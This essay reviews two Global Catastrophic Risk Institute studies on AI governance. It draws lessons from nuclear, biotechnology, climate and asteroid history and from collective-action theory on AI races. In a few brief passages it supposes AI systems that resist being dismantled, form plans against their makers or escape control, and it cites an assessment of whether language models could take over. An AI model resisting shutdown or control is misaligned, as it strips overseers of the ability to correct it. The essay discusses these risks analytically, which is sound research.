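# Lessons for AI from other global risks and from collective action: two studies by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

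## What are the two studies, and can one risk teach us about another?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a nonprofit think tank that works on events that could harm or destroy human civilisation worldwide. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. In 2021 and 2022, GCRI researchers published two studies that apply existing knowledge to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, institutions and habits that steer how people build and use it. In one, they compare AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. In the other, they apply to AI what social scientists know about cooperation and why it fails.

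A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, up to the end of civilisation. Researchers disagree about how severe the harm must be to count. According to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum has argued that earlier studies defined the term too restrictively, and that the uncertainty about extreme climate change is a reason to include it. According to GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, AI qualifies because future systems could be too capable for people to control, and people might then be unable to stop them from causing a catastrophe.

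### An institute that studies many risks together

GCRI treats these dangers as a single field. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) call the method integrated assessment, which combines several lines of research on one practical problem. A researcher who knows several risks can apply lessons from one to another and compare them to decide which deserves attention first. Another reason to study the risks together is that a remedy for one may make another worse. In a 2019 study of asteroid defence, for example, Baum asked whether a programme to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would reduce the risk of a collision by more than it raised the risk of violent conflict.

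The authors had studied the older risks themselves. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a doctoral dissertation on the economics of climate change and, before 2019, papers on dangerous bioengineering, accidental nuclear war and the human consequences of asteroid impacts. His co-authors on the comparison of risks were Robert de Neufville, GCRI's director of communications; Barrett, then its director of research; and Gary Ackerman, a senior advisor. De Neufville and Baum wrote the study of cooperation.

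GCRI has since shrunk from its peak of five core staff in 2021–2022. Late in 2024 Barrett took a post at the US Department of Homeland Security, which left Baum as the only core team member, and Baum considered disbanding the institute. In GCRI's annual report he took full responsibility for its size, but added that the people around him were more interested in work on single risks than in a cross-risk agenda. Grants also fell. Among the major grants Baum lists, one foundation gave $900,000 for GCRI's AI projects from 2019 to 2022, and the only later grant is $53,000 in 2024.

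The institute is still publishing. On his website, Baum (2026) describes a continuing series on democracy and catastrophic risk, two AI commentaries from April and July 2026, and an August 2026 report on militaries, written with four co-authors. In 2024 he assessed large language models, the technology behind chatbots, against a seven-part framework for judging whether AI could take over the world, and found that they fell short on all seven parts. Models have improved greatly since, but he still thinks an imminent takeover is unlikely, though he admits to "some worrying uncertainty".

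Baum has changed his mind more about his own profession. He now writes that experts like him mostly gave politically neutral advice straight to officials, which cut ordinary citizens out of policy and built no political force to push back when officials went wrong. Both studies predate this change, which affects what one can expect of them as guides to action.

### The chapter and the article

In *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*, Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022) ask what the young study of AI risk can learn from risks that researchers have examined for longer. GCRI posted the chapter in 2019, and CRC Press published it on 24 April 2022 in *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Maurizio Tinnirello (pp. 103–131). The second study, "Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence: A Primer and Review", appeared in the journal *Technology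 in Society* in August 2021. The account of their arguments here follows the summaries de Neufville wrote for GCRI's website.

In collective action, the actions of two or more agents combine to produce a result. According to GCRI's summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, safe and beneficial AI depends on what many different people do. A lot had already been written about collective action on AI by 2021, but de Neufville and Baum found most of it poorly grounded in the wider social science of cooperation. They wrote their review to supply that grounding for social scientists, computer scientists, policy analysts, officials and others. Much of the review concerns races to build AI, including races towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A 2020 GCRI survey had counted 72 AGI projects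 in 37 countries.

GCRI presents the article as building on the chapter, and both discuss races, since the chapter's comparisons include the contest to build the first nuclear weapons. The chapter draws lessons for AI from particular cases, whereas the article starts from a general theory that already specifies which features of a situation matter, such as whether the participants' interests conflict. Such a theory can make comparisons between cases more rigorous, because it gives a reason to treat some resemblances as important and ignore others.

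Both studies also predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The commercial boom that followed could not have shaped their argument, so it is a fair test of that argument.

Scholars paid the chapter little attention. Scopus, an academic citation database, had recorded two citations of it by 30 April 2026, four years after it came out in print. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised the article in its newsletter, the AI Ethics Brief. This is limited evidence of how the two works were received, and it has little bearing on whether their arguments are right.

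### How an argument from analogy works

To argue from one risk to another, a researcher identifies a feature the two share, finds out what that feature caused in the older case, and then asks whether the same cause is at work in AI. Most weak analogies fail at this last step, because a resemblance alone is no basis for a prediction.

Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the key can read them, is a good example. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), the first publication in the "What Is AI Like?" series from RAND, an American research organisation, compares it with AI. The end product of both is not a physical thing. The US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading by controlling exports, and failed. Knowledge of the algorithms spread anyway, as did free software such as OpenPGP, and American free-speech protections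 made the legal basis of the controls doubtful.

The same cause is present in AI once a model is finished. A model consists of code and weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who obtains those files can copy them. It is less clear whether the cause applies to making a frontier model, because training one takes specialised chips, and governments can restrict their sale, as the United States was already doing in 2023. Vermeer therefore advises policymakers to be wary of any measure that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights. He adds that control of hardware could fail too, if people become able to build dangerous models on general-purpose computers. The encryption case therefore suggests that the success of controls on AI depends on whether they restrict something people can't easily copy or do without.

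### Is AI too different?

A sceptic can reply that AI differs from every older risk in ways that matter more than the similarities. Software can be copied freely, whereas efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have relied on monitoring physical things such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles. Vermeer concedes that the nuclear model would be of limited use if AI had no comparable physical assets. Private companies also lead AI development, and commercial uses have driven it, while military uses dominated the politics of nuclear technology from the start. Finally, AI systems may act on their own and, unlike warheads, might resist people who try to dismantle them.

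Some of these differences weaken the comparison more than others. Copying has a precedent in biology, since a modified microbe multiplies without anyone's help, and scientists in the 1970s worried about that. Private development has precedents in the fossil fuel industry and in genetic engineering. But none of the cases that GCRI or RAND chose involves a technology that might form plans against its makers, so the sceptic's objection is sound on that point.

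Advocates also tend to pick the analogy that suits them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees civilian nuclear programmes. Signatories of a 2023 statement that Mozilla published asked for openness and broad access, much as the builders of the internet had. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in the largest AI experiments, similar to genetic engineers' moratoria. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already comparing AI to them.

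A single case can support opposite conclusions. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Aidinoff and Kaiser observe that many commentators want a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Some mean a large coordinated effort to solve technical problems, while others mean tight control over information.

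### Using several partial analogies

The best answer to these objections is to use several imperfect cases, so that readers can see in each what the others leave out. Vermeer does this by sorting his four technologies according to features that affect how governments can manage them.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
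| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entering the field | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

His advice therefore depends on what AI turns out to be like. If AI threatens broad harm, costs a lot to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, then parts of nuclear governance may suit it, perhaps including an international agency. If the risks turn out to be minimal, private bodies could set standards by consensus, as they have for the internet. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, he prefers the approach taken with genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules, to the aggressive controls that failed for encryption. He concludes that AI resembles all these technologies but does not fully match any of them.

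This is more useful than a single comparison because it shows policymakers what to find out, but it has weaknesses. One model can belong under two headings, since it may cost a fortune to train and almost nothing to copy. The table's entries also depend on how broadly each technology is defined. Vermeer records no military use for genetic engineering because he limits the case to policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and leaves out biological weapons. GCRI defines biotechnology more broadly and includes the dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new or stronger abilities. Under that broader definition, biotechnology is a much closer match with AI.

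Comparing risks can also explain why a policy failed. Genetic engineers kept to their 1970s moratorium when they were a small community that agreed on the risks. From this and later, less successful attempts, Vermeer concludes that a pause in AI research is unlikely to hold without similar agreement. He notes that even many signatories of the 2023 call for a pause ignored it. He wrote this after the call had failed, so he was explaining the failure rather than predicting it.

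Aidinoff and Kaiser compare three histories that offer different lessons. In the nuclear case, the American state controlled too much. Officials used secrecy to silence critics and obstruct legitimate research, while the Soviet Union built its own bombs anyway. With recombinant DNA, scientists began by policing themselves, but the rules that lasted came from long negotiation with city councils and residents. The polygraph, or lie detector, was controlled too little. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, tried his machine on a real theft in 1921, and newspapers took it up eagerly. After a trial in 1922, a federal court ruled that scientific evidence must rest on methods generally accepted among scientists, and the polygraph failed that test. The rule didn't apply to employers, and by 1983 those outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year in the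 United States to screen people for jobs, according to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment.

Someone who knew only the nuclear history might conclude that governments should leave a new technology alone, the opposite of what the polygraph's history might suggest. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from all three cases that experts' self-policing is never enough, that oversight has to include people outside the research community, and that reviews must recur as a technology and its uses change. They think facial recognition is following the same course as the polygraph. American police forces buy these systems without regulation or common standards, although federal tests of nearly 200 algorithms found false matches a hundred times more often for images of West African men than of Eastern European men.

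Adding more cases can correct errors only where the cases differ, and none of them involves a machine that acts on its own account. Comparison is therefore a poor guide to how an advanced AI system would behave, but a better one to how companies, scientists, governments and the public behave around a danger, which is the part of the problem GCRI mainly works on. The overarching lessons in GCRI's summary of *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* all concern this part, dealing with motives, perceptions, vested interests and political conditions.

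RAND and GCRI both use nuclear weapons and biotechnology as cases. Vermeer adds two more technologies, while GCRI adds global warming and asteroids because it is comparing risks rather than inventions. An asteroid has no developer, investors or military sponsor, but policymakers still had to learn to take the risk seriously.

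## What do biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids teach about AI?

GCRI compares each of the four risks with AI for a different reason. Like AI, biotechnology is risky but has many beneficial uses. Nuclear weapons matter strategically to the major military powers. Global warming comes partly from powerful, profit-seeking corporations, and an asteroid impact could be as severe as anything people fear from AI. Historians and participants have described the episodes behind these comparisons in much more detail than GCRI's short summary does, and some of that detail complicates the lessons.

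### Biotechnology: a pause, then two years of argument

By the mid-1970s, molecular biologists could join DNA from different organisms into new sequences, known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that disease-causing bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or that cancer-causing genes might end up in harmless microbes. As Aidinoff and Kaiser point out in Issues in Science and Technology, the work needed only benchtop equipment, and scientists did it in ordinary laboratories in the middle of cities. A group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published an open letter asking colleagues to stop such experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most did.

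In February 1975 the group met a larger number of colleagues at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Almost everyone there was a life scientist. They recommended extending the pause and proposed a way to assess experiments and contain the dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, made these recommendations the core of its guidelines, which applied only to researchers it funded.

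On the evening of that announcement, Alfred Vellucci, mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the experiments. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are in his city. A new review board had to agree on rules that the city council would accept, or the council might ban the research. The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. Scientists explained their plans to non-specialists, and people argued over rival safety proposals. Residents wanted a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The council passed its ordinance in February 1977, two years after Asilomar. Civic groups in six other cities also worked out local rules.

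Cambridge then became a centre of biotechnology, nicknamed Genetown. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit much of this to the trust the hearings built. The case is evidence that strict local rules need not drive an industry away. It is weaker evidence that they help create one, because Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway.

GCRI pairs Asilomar with the dispute over gain-of-function research, which it describes as ongoing. That dispute is harder to settle. The biologists of 1975 feared an organism that nobody wanted, and containment was a reasonable answer. Gain-of-function experiments are often meant to produce a more dangerous pathogen, so people have to decide whether anyone should make it at all. AI developers face a similar difficulty when customers will pay for a worrying ability, such as skill at finding flaws in software.

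The main difference from AI is commercial. Biotechnology companies started in Cambridge after the city had set its rules, so the scientists who paused lost some research time but little income. AI companies already have customers and investors. They can also serve a city from computers far away, so its council has no laboratory to inspect.

### Nuclear weapons: what the silence gave away

In December 1938, physicists found the first evidence of nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb. By April 1939, the German education ministry was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on military uses. Japan's government began a study of fission weapons that month, and several British physicists urged their own government to secure uranium ore from the Belgian Congo.

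From the spring of 1939, the émigré physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing new findings on fission. They refused, because publication brought them credit for their discoveries. Szilard then proposed that they send papers to journals as usual, so that each discovery had a clear record, and that editors hold back the sensitive ones until they were safe to print. The scheme was awkward to run, but some journals adopted it.

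In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission were becoming scarce in the *Physical Review*, an American journal. They took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility and pressed Moscow harder to act. Kurchatov had told the Soviet government about fission's military potential in 1939, so the silence strengthened an existing case. This history doesn't show how much the missing papers slowed anyone down. But it is a warning to any government or AI company that suddenly stops publishing on a subject, since competitors may conclude that the subject is worth pursuing.

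*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) uses the first nuclear test as an example of a choice in which success could greatly improve the human condition and failure could end civilisation. Before the Trinity test of 1945, some of the physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance exceptionally small, yet their report on the question called further work "highly desirable". Germany had surrendered by the time of the test and Japan was close to defeat, but American leaders went ahead, hoping that the bomb would spare them a long invasion. Countries have since set off more than 2,000 nuclear bombs in tests. Physicists now understand why the atmosphere did not burn, but that doesn't settle whether the risk was reasonable given what they knew in 1945.

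The Trinity test also differed from AI development. The bomb was a government project with a definite end, and there was one moment when the people in charge had to decide whether to take the risk. AI companies release one system after another, each somewhat more capable than the last, and may never reach such an obvious point to stop and check.

### Global warming: companies with a reason to doubt

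GCRI thinks AI companies could play down the risks of AI as the fossil fuel industry has played down the danger of global warming. A company that sells fuel loses money if governments restrict its use, and it can delay restrictions by keeping the danger in doubt, without having to prove that fuel is safe. AI companies would have even more room for this strategy, because nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe the way scientists measure temperatures.

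People knew the danger, but emissions rose steadily, and Baum noted in 2014 that forecasters expected them to keep rising. In the summer of 2010, floods covered about a fifth of Pakistan, and people in Moscow wore masks because of wildfire smoke. Scientists expect more such events as the planet warms. Industry lobbying only partly explains the inaction, because people everywhere also wanted cheap energy.

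The delay in cutting emissions has led some observers to despair and turn to stratospheric geoengineering, in which aircraft or other devices would put particles high in the atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic interrupted the work, temperatures would rise rapidly when people were least able to cope. Baum calls this a double catastrophe and thinks it could lead to human extinction. AI policy could follow the same pattern if governments put off moderate controls until only drastic and risky ones are left.

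Unlike the oil companies, however, some AI companies have leaders who talk openly about the danger, as Sam Altman did when he suggested an international agency for AI. Such talk may also benefit a company by making its product sound powerful and its managers responsible. The comparison with fossil fuels is therefore more useful for judging which rules the companies accept than what they say about risk.

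### Asteroids: from jokes to a search programme

Asteroids a kilometre wide, large enough to cause a possible global catastrophe, strike the Earth about once in 700,000 years, according to Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023) in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*. For years, asteroid researchers had to contend with the "giggle factor", the tendency to laugh off a risk because it is so large and unlikely that it sounds like the plot of a film.

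One of those researchers gives a first-hand account in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman 1998). At a workshop in Colorado in July 1981, scientists, engineers and military experts estimated the risk and discussed how to reduce it. They wrote a 90-page draft report, but the overworked chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, never finished it. Congress became interested only after the astronomer David Morrison briefed about 25 of its staff in June 1989. The following year, a House committee directed NASA, the US space agency, to study how to find dangerous asteroids faster and how to deflect or destroy them. The detection study proposed six new telescopes, which would cost $50 million plus about $10 million a year to run.

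By then, columnists and humorists had made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about asteroids in a speech to aerospace engineers. The experts on deflection met in early 1992 at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the organisers kept the press out. Journalists suspected that weapons designers wanted new work now that the Cold War was over. NASA printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. It had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for better searches, but less than $500,000 was left when it handed out the money in 1993.

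In July 1994 a comet crashed into Jupiter, and attitudes changed. The impacts left black spots as large as the Earth, which people could see at home through small telescopes. Congress asked NASA for a new plan before the impacts had ended. A committee proposed a ten-year search costing about $60 million, but in August 1995 NASA advised against it because of budget pressure, and Congress held no hearings.

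A false alarm helped revive the idea. On 11 March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid a mile wide might hit the Earth in 2028, and corrected the mistake a day later. That May, members of Congress from both parties criticised NASA's inattention at a hearing. Two disaster films about impacts came out that summer. In July NASA announced an office for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets that come close to Earth's orbit. NASA was then spending between $1.4 million and $1.8 million a year on the search.

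The target set in 1998 was to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. NASA had no money for a purpose-built network, so astronomers refurbished old, little-used telescopes. They reached the target at the end of 2010, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. They could estimate their progress even though nobody knew the total in advance. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's asteroid office, explains in an interview with Goss, in *Vermin of the Skies*, that if nine out of every ten large objects a search finds are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 90% complete.

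NASA has made less progress on the next target. In 2005 Congress told it to find, by 2020, 90% of the objects at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region. Mark (2009), in *No Funds Existing for Deadly Asteroid Discovery*, reported that lawmakers had still not funded the work. By late 2024 NASA had found only about 44%, according to the House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics' *From Detection to Deflection* (2025). In October 2026 NASA was still building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for this search (NASA, 2026), which it expects to launch by June 2028.

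Even so, official attitudes have changed a great deal. NASA's planetary defence budget had reached about $150 million a year by the early 2020s, though this covers more than searching. In 2022 the agency crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by 32 minutes. In February 2025 NASA put the chance of an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 at 3.1%. Further observations had cut that figure to almost nothing by the time the House subcommittee used the case to argue for better preparation. China now plans a warning system too, with spacecraft to spot objects coming from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground see poorly (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*).

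GCRI is therefore right that policymakers can learn to take seriously a risk that sounds laughable. But 17 years passed between the Colorado workshop and the first search target, and asteroids were an easier problem than AI. No industry opposed the search, and one country could do most of it. NASA has funded more than 98% of all discoveries of near-Earth objects. The historian Bess lists AI with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as dangers that need global solutions. AI researchers also have no equivalent of the asteroid catalogue to help them estimate what share of the dangers they have found.

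### GCRI's four lessons

GCRI concludes from these cases that extreme severity may not be enough to make people reduce a risk. The 17-year delay over asteroids supports this, and volcanoes are stronger evidence. Mani and colleagues estimate a one-in-six chance this century of an eruption on the scale of Tambora, which in 1815 released enough sulphur to cool Europe's next summer by one or two degrees. Such an eruption is over a thousand times more likely than the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid, yet few people work on reducing the harm, largely because they assume nothing can be done. Funding seems to depend as much on whether there is an affordable remedy as on the size of the danger. The biologists who stopped work before Asilomar are a counterexample, since they acted on harms that had not yet happened, although they gave up little by pausing.

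GCRI also argues that people's incentives and their cultural and intellectual outlook affect how they perceive a risk, perhaps most of all when its size is uncertain. The 1992 meeting at Los Alamos is an example. According to Chapman, a flawed analysis had persuaded many weapons researchers that small, frequent asteroids were a great danger. These asteroids resembled the missiles that the same laboratories had been designing systems to shoot down. Astronomers replied that small asteroids burn up in the atmosphere and that the large ones mattered, but critics noticed that astronomers wanted money for telescopes. NASA's head of space science thought the subject competed with basic research, and the astronomer Carl Sagan feared that a madman could use deflection technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Berg's group is again the exception, because its members saw a danger in research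 they wanted to do themselves.

GCRI argues that a policy's success often depends on support from people who stand to lose by it. Szilard learned this when physicists rejected his first plan, which would have denied them credit for their work. His second plan protected that credit, and some journals adopted it. The asteroid search is a counterexample. NASA managers and planetary astronomers worried that it would take money from other science, but Congress kept pushing until the search grew. However, those managers and astronomers had little to lose compared with AI companies facing limits on their main product.

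Finally, GCRI argues that wider social and political conditions shape both the risks and the response. Nuclear history supports this best. After World War II, the Federation of Atomic Scientists had some early success lobbying for civilian control of nuclear technology. As the Cold War set in, the FBI and a congressional committee pursued its members with leaks and accusations of communist sympathies. The asteroid search was less exposed to politics because the two American parties never seriously disagreed about it, but it still lost momentum when the Republicans won the House and a key Democratic staff member left.

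### The US president changes his tone

President Donald Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are a chance to test two of these lessons on AI. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

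This fits the lesson about severity. The feared outcome, the end of humanity, was just as bad in September as in November, so its severity cannot by itself explain why he changed his tone. He also admitted that AI needs managing, but this did not lead him to support strong regulation. The task force is some evidence of action, but the asteroid case is a reason for caution, because NASA's new office in 1998 came with little new money and Congress left its 2005 target unfunded for years. Almost any behaviour by a president would fit the lesson about severity, though, because GCRI says only that severity *may* not be sufficient.

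The lesson about political conditions explains more. Trump's limits on what he would accept came from rivalry with China and his opposition to regulation, neither of which depends on how dangerous AI is. His first reaction also differed from the laughter that Quayle met. Calling a risk a hoax means accusing someone of deception, and a persuasive estimate of the danger may do little to answer that charge if listeners distrust the people who made the estimate.

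## What kinds of collective action does AI require, and when is a race dangerous?

Trump's concern about falling behind China is typical of a collective action problem, because a government may want stricter rules but refuse to be the only one that has them. GCRI's article on collective action sorts such situations by whether the participants' interests conflict, what kind of good is at stake, and whether the result depends on one actor or several.

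According to GCRI, people need to act collectively to set rules and standards for AI, steer developers towards AI that benefits the public as well as its makers, and avoid competition or conflict that would make AI unsafe. Some of these tasks are much easier than others.

### Shared and conflicting interests

In a coordination problem, interests mostly align and the difficulty is settling on the same choice. GCRI's example is a common platform for AI. Suppose developers want a standard way to connect AI models to other software. Each may prefer its own design, but once most use one standard, a developer who leaves it loses compatibility with everyone else, so nobody has to enforce the agreement.

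Suppose instead that companies agree to test each new model for three extra months. Each company gains if its rivals keep this promise, and gains more if it breaks its own and releases first. If they all reason this way, they all release early and nobody gets ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if they all cooperated.

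One agreement can involve both problems. Companies may quickly settle on a common safety test, since they all benefit from one that customers recognise, but each may later have a reason to skimp on it. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that the agreement will hold.

### Four types of good

A good is excludable if its owner can withhold it from people who don't pay or contribute, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less of it for others. The economist Paul Samuelson founded the modern theory of public goods in 1954, as Pickhardt (2009) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. Samuelson distinguished private goods, which have both properties, from public goods, which have neither. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) describes two later additions in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*. James Buchanan added club goods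 in 1965, and Elinor and Vincent Ostrom added common-pool resources, such as fisheries, in 1977. The Ostroms also renamed club goods "toll goods" because public bodies supply them too.

Economists have since applied these ideas to AI. In March 2025, sixteen researchers from Britain, China and elsewhere published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which draws on experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The international examples in this table come from that paper, and the AI examples are illustrative.

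| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve; AI chips | Club or toll good: a satellite network; a chatbot sold by subscription |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource: ocean fish; public trust in AI products | Public good: a stable climate; published safety research |

GCRI thinks interests are usually easiest to align over goods that are excludable but not rivalrous, because suppliers can charge for them and the supply doesn't run out. A subscription chatbot roughly fits, though each extra user takes up some computing power. Cases like this are why Ostrom treats both properties as matters of degree.

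A chatbot is a toll good because the company can charge people to use it, but protection from its accidents is a public good because the company can't charge everyone who benefits. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, compares AI accidents with a possible brake fault that led to the recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018. Such a fault endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought the cars. A company has too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless the law or public pressure makes it pay.

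Goods can also change type. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022), whether a good is excludable depends on the technology and institutions of the time. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can refuse to serve a customer, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the company permanently loses that power. Open release therefore spreads the benefits more widely, but it also means nobody can cut off a dangerous user.

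### One actor or many

Some public goods need only one successful supplier. If one country deflects an asteroid, every country is safe. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?*, calls these single best efforts and distinguishes them from weakest links and aggregate efforts. Everyone gets an amount of the good equal to the largest contribution for a single best effort, the smallest for a weakest link, and the sum of all contributions for an aggregate effort.

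The difference affects free riding, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. The lowest contributor to a weakest-link good can't rely on anyone else to make up the shortfall. With a best-effort good, a second success adds nothing, so everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who moved one after another. As they had predicted, free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-effort ones.

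AI safety involves all three kinds of collective action. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that software behaves as intended, would be a best-effort problem, since others could adopt it once someone had found it. Common standards for assessing safety require an aggregate effort, and developers may move to countries with lighter rules if too few governments take part. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link problem, because an unsafe system built in one country can harm people in every other country.

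The experiments are encouraging about weakest-link problems, but their results may not carry over to AI. A player who values the good has a strong reason to keep up with the rest, while a government that doubts the danger, or hopes to attract developers by having few rules, has much less reason to do so, and others can't make up for its neglect. Research breakthroughs may be easier to achieve, because a rich country or company can pay for one even if nobody else helps.

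### Two developers: an illustration

This example uses invented numbers. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or fast.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 each, when they would each have gotten 3 if both had been careful.

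Trust doesn't help here, because A does better by rushing even if A is certain that B will be careful. An inspector who only reported what each developer was doing wouldn't help either.

Now suppose that a lone rusher gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid a hasty product when a careful one is on sale. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It is now stable for both to be careful, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. But it is still stable for both to rush, because a developer who turns careful while the other rushes drops from 2 to 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

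In this second game, the outcome depends on how much the players trust each other. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p to A on average, while rushing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A should be careful if p is above one half. Verification can help in this game, because evidence that B is keeping its word raises p.

Askell and colleagues' general rule is that a developer should cooperate, by being careful, if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Here p is the probability that the other developer is careful, and the other letters are the developer's own payoffs: a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it rushes and d if both rush. From this rule they derive five factors that favour cooperation: high trust (p is high), shared upside (a is high), low exposure (a developer loses little if it is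 careful alone), low advantage (it gains little by rushing alone) and shared downside (both do badly if both rush).

These factors can partly substitute for one another. In the second game, cutting the lone rusher's payoff again, from 2 to 0, lowers the trust A needs from a half to a quarter. If that payoff stays at 2 but a lone careful developer gets 1.5 instead of 1, the trust A needs falls to a third. People who can't make rivals trust each other may still be able to reduce what a developer loses when its trust is misplaced.

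A penalty on everyone who rushes works differently from customers who shun a lone rusher. If a regulator took 2 from any developer that rushed in the original game, a lone rusher would get 2 and two rushers would get nothing. Each developer would then do better by being careful, whatever the other did, so they wouldn't need to trust each other. The regulator would need good inspectors, though. If inspectors caught only half of those who rushed, the penalty would have to be more than 2 to have this effect.

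Companies also interact repeatedly, not just in a single game. This generally makes collective action problems easier to solve, because a company that cheats may face retaliation later. But Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is so rapid that a single lead decides the outcome, developers may act as if they were playing only once.

### When a race is dangerous

An AI race is a competition to be first to develop or deploy an AI capability. GCRI holds that races are not necessarily dangerous and might bring beneficial AI sooner. They become dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with the public interest in safety. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in a price war also have a collective action problem, since each would earn more if they all kept prices high. Their customers benefit from this failure to cooperate, and competition law exists partly to stop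 companies from cooperating on prices.

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they don't generally compete by making their products less safe. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Writing in 2019, they expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because customers could not judge a complex model's safety and few laws dealt specifically with AI.

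Being first may also be worth less than racers believe. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer. The race may also never end, with companies always competing to stay ahead. There would then be no single prize that could justify an extreme gamble, but companies close together would still have a reason to hurry.

The literature that GCRI reviewed deals mainly with near-term races to build military AI and long-term races to build AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Companies also race in the near term to sell products, which may be harmless where customers can easily see and avoid a bad product. A military race is more worrying because secrecy hides a system's faults and the rival is a potential enemy. According to *AI race*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism,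 races between governments could also do more than races between companies to destabilize the world and raise the chance of war between great powers.

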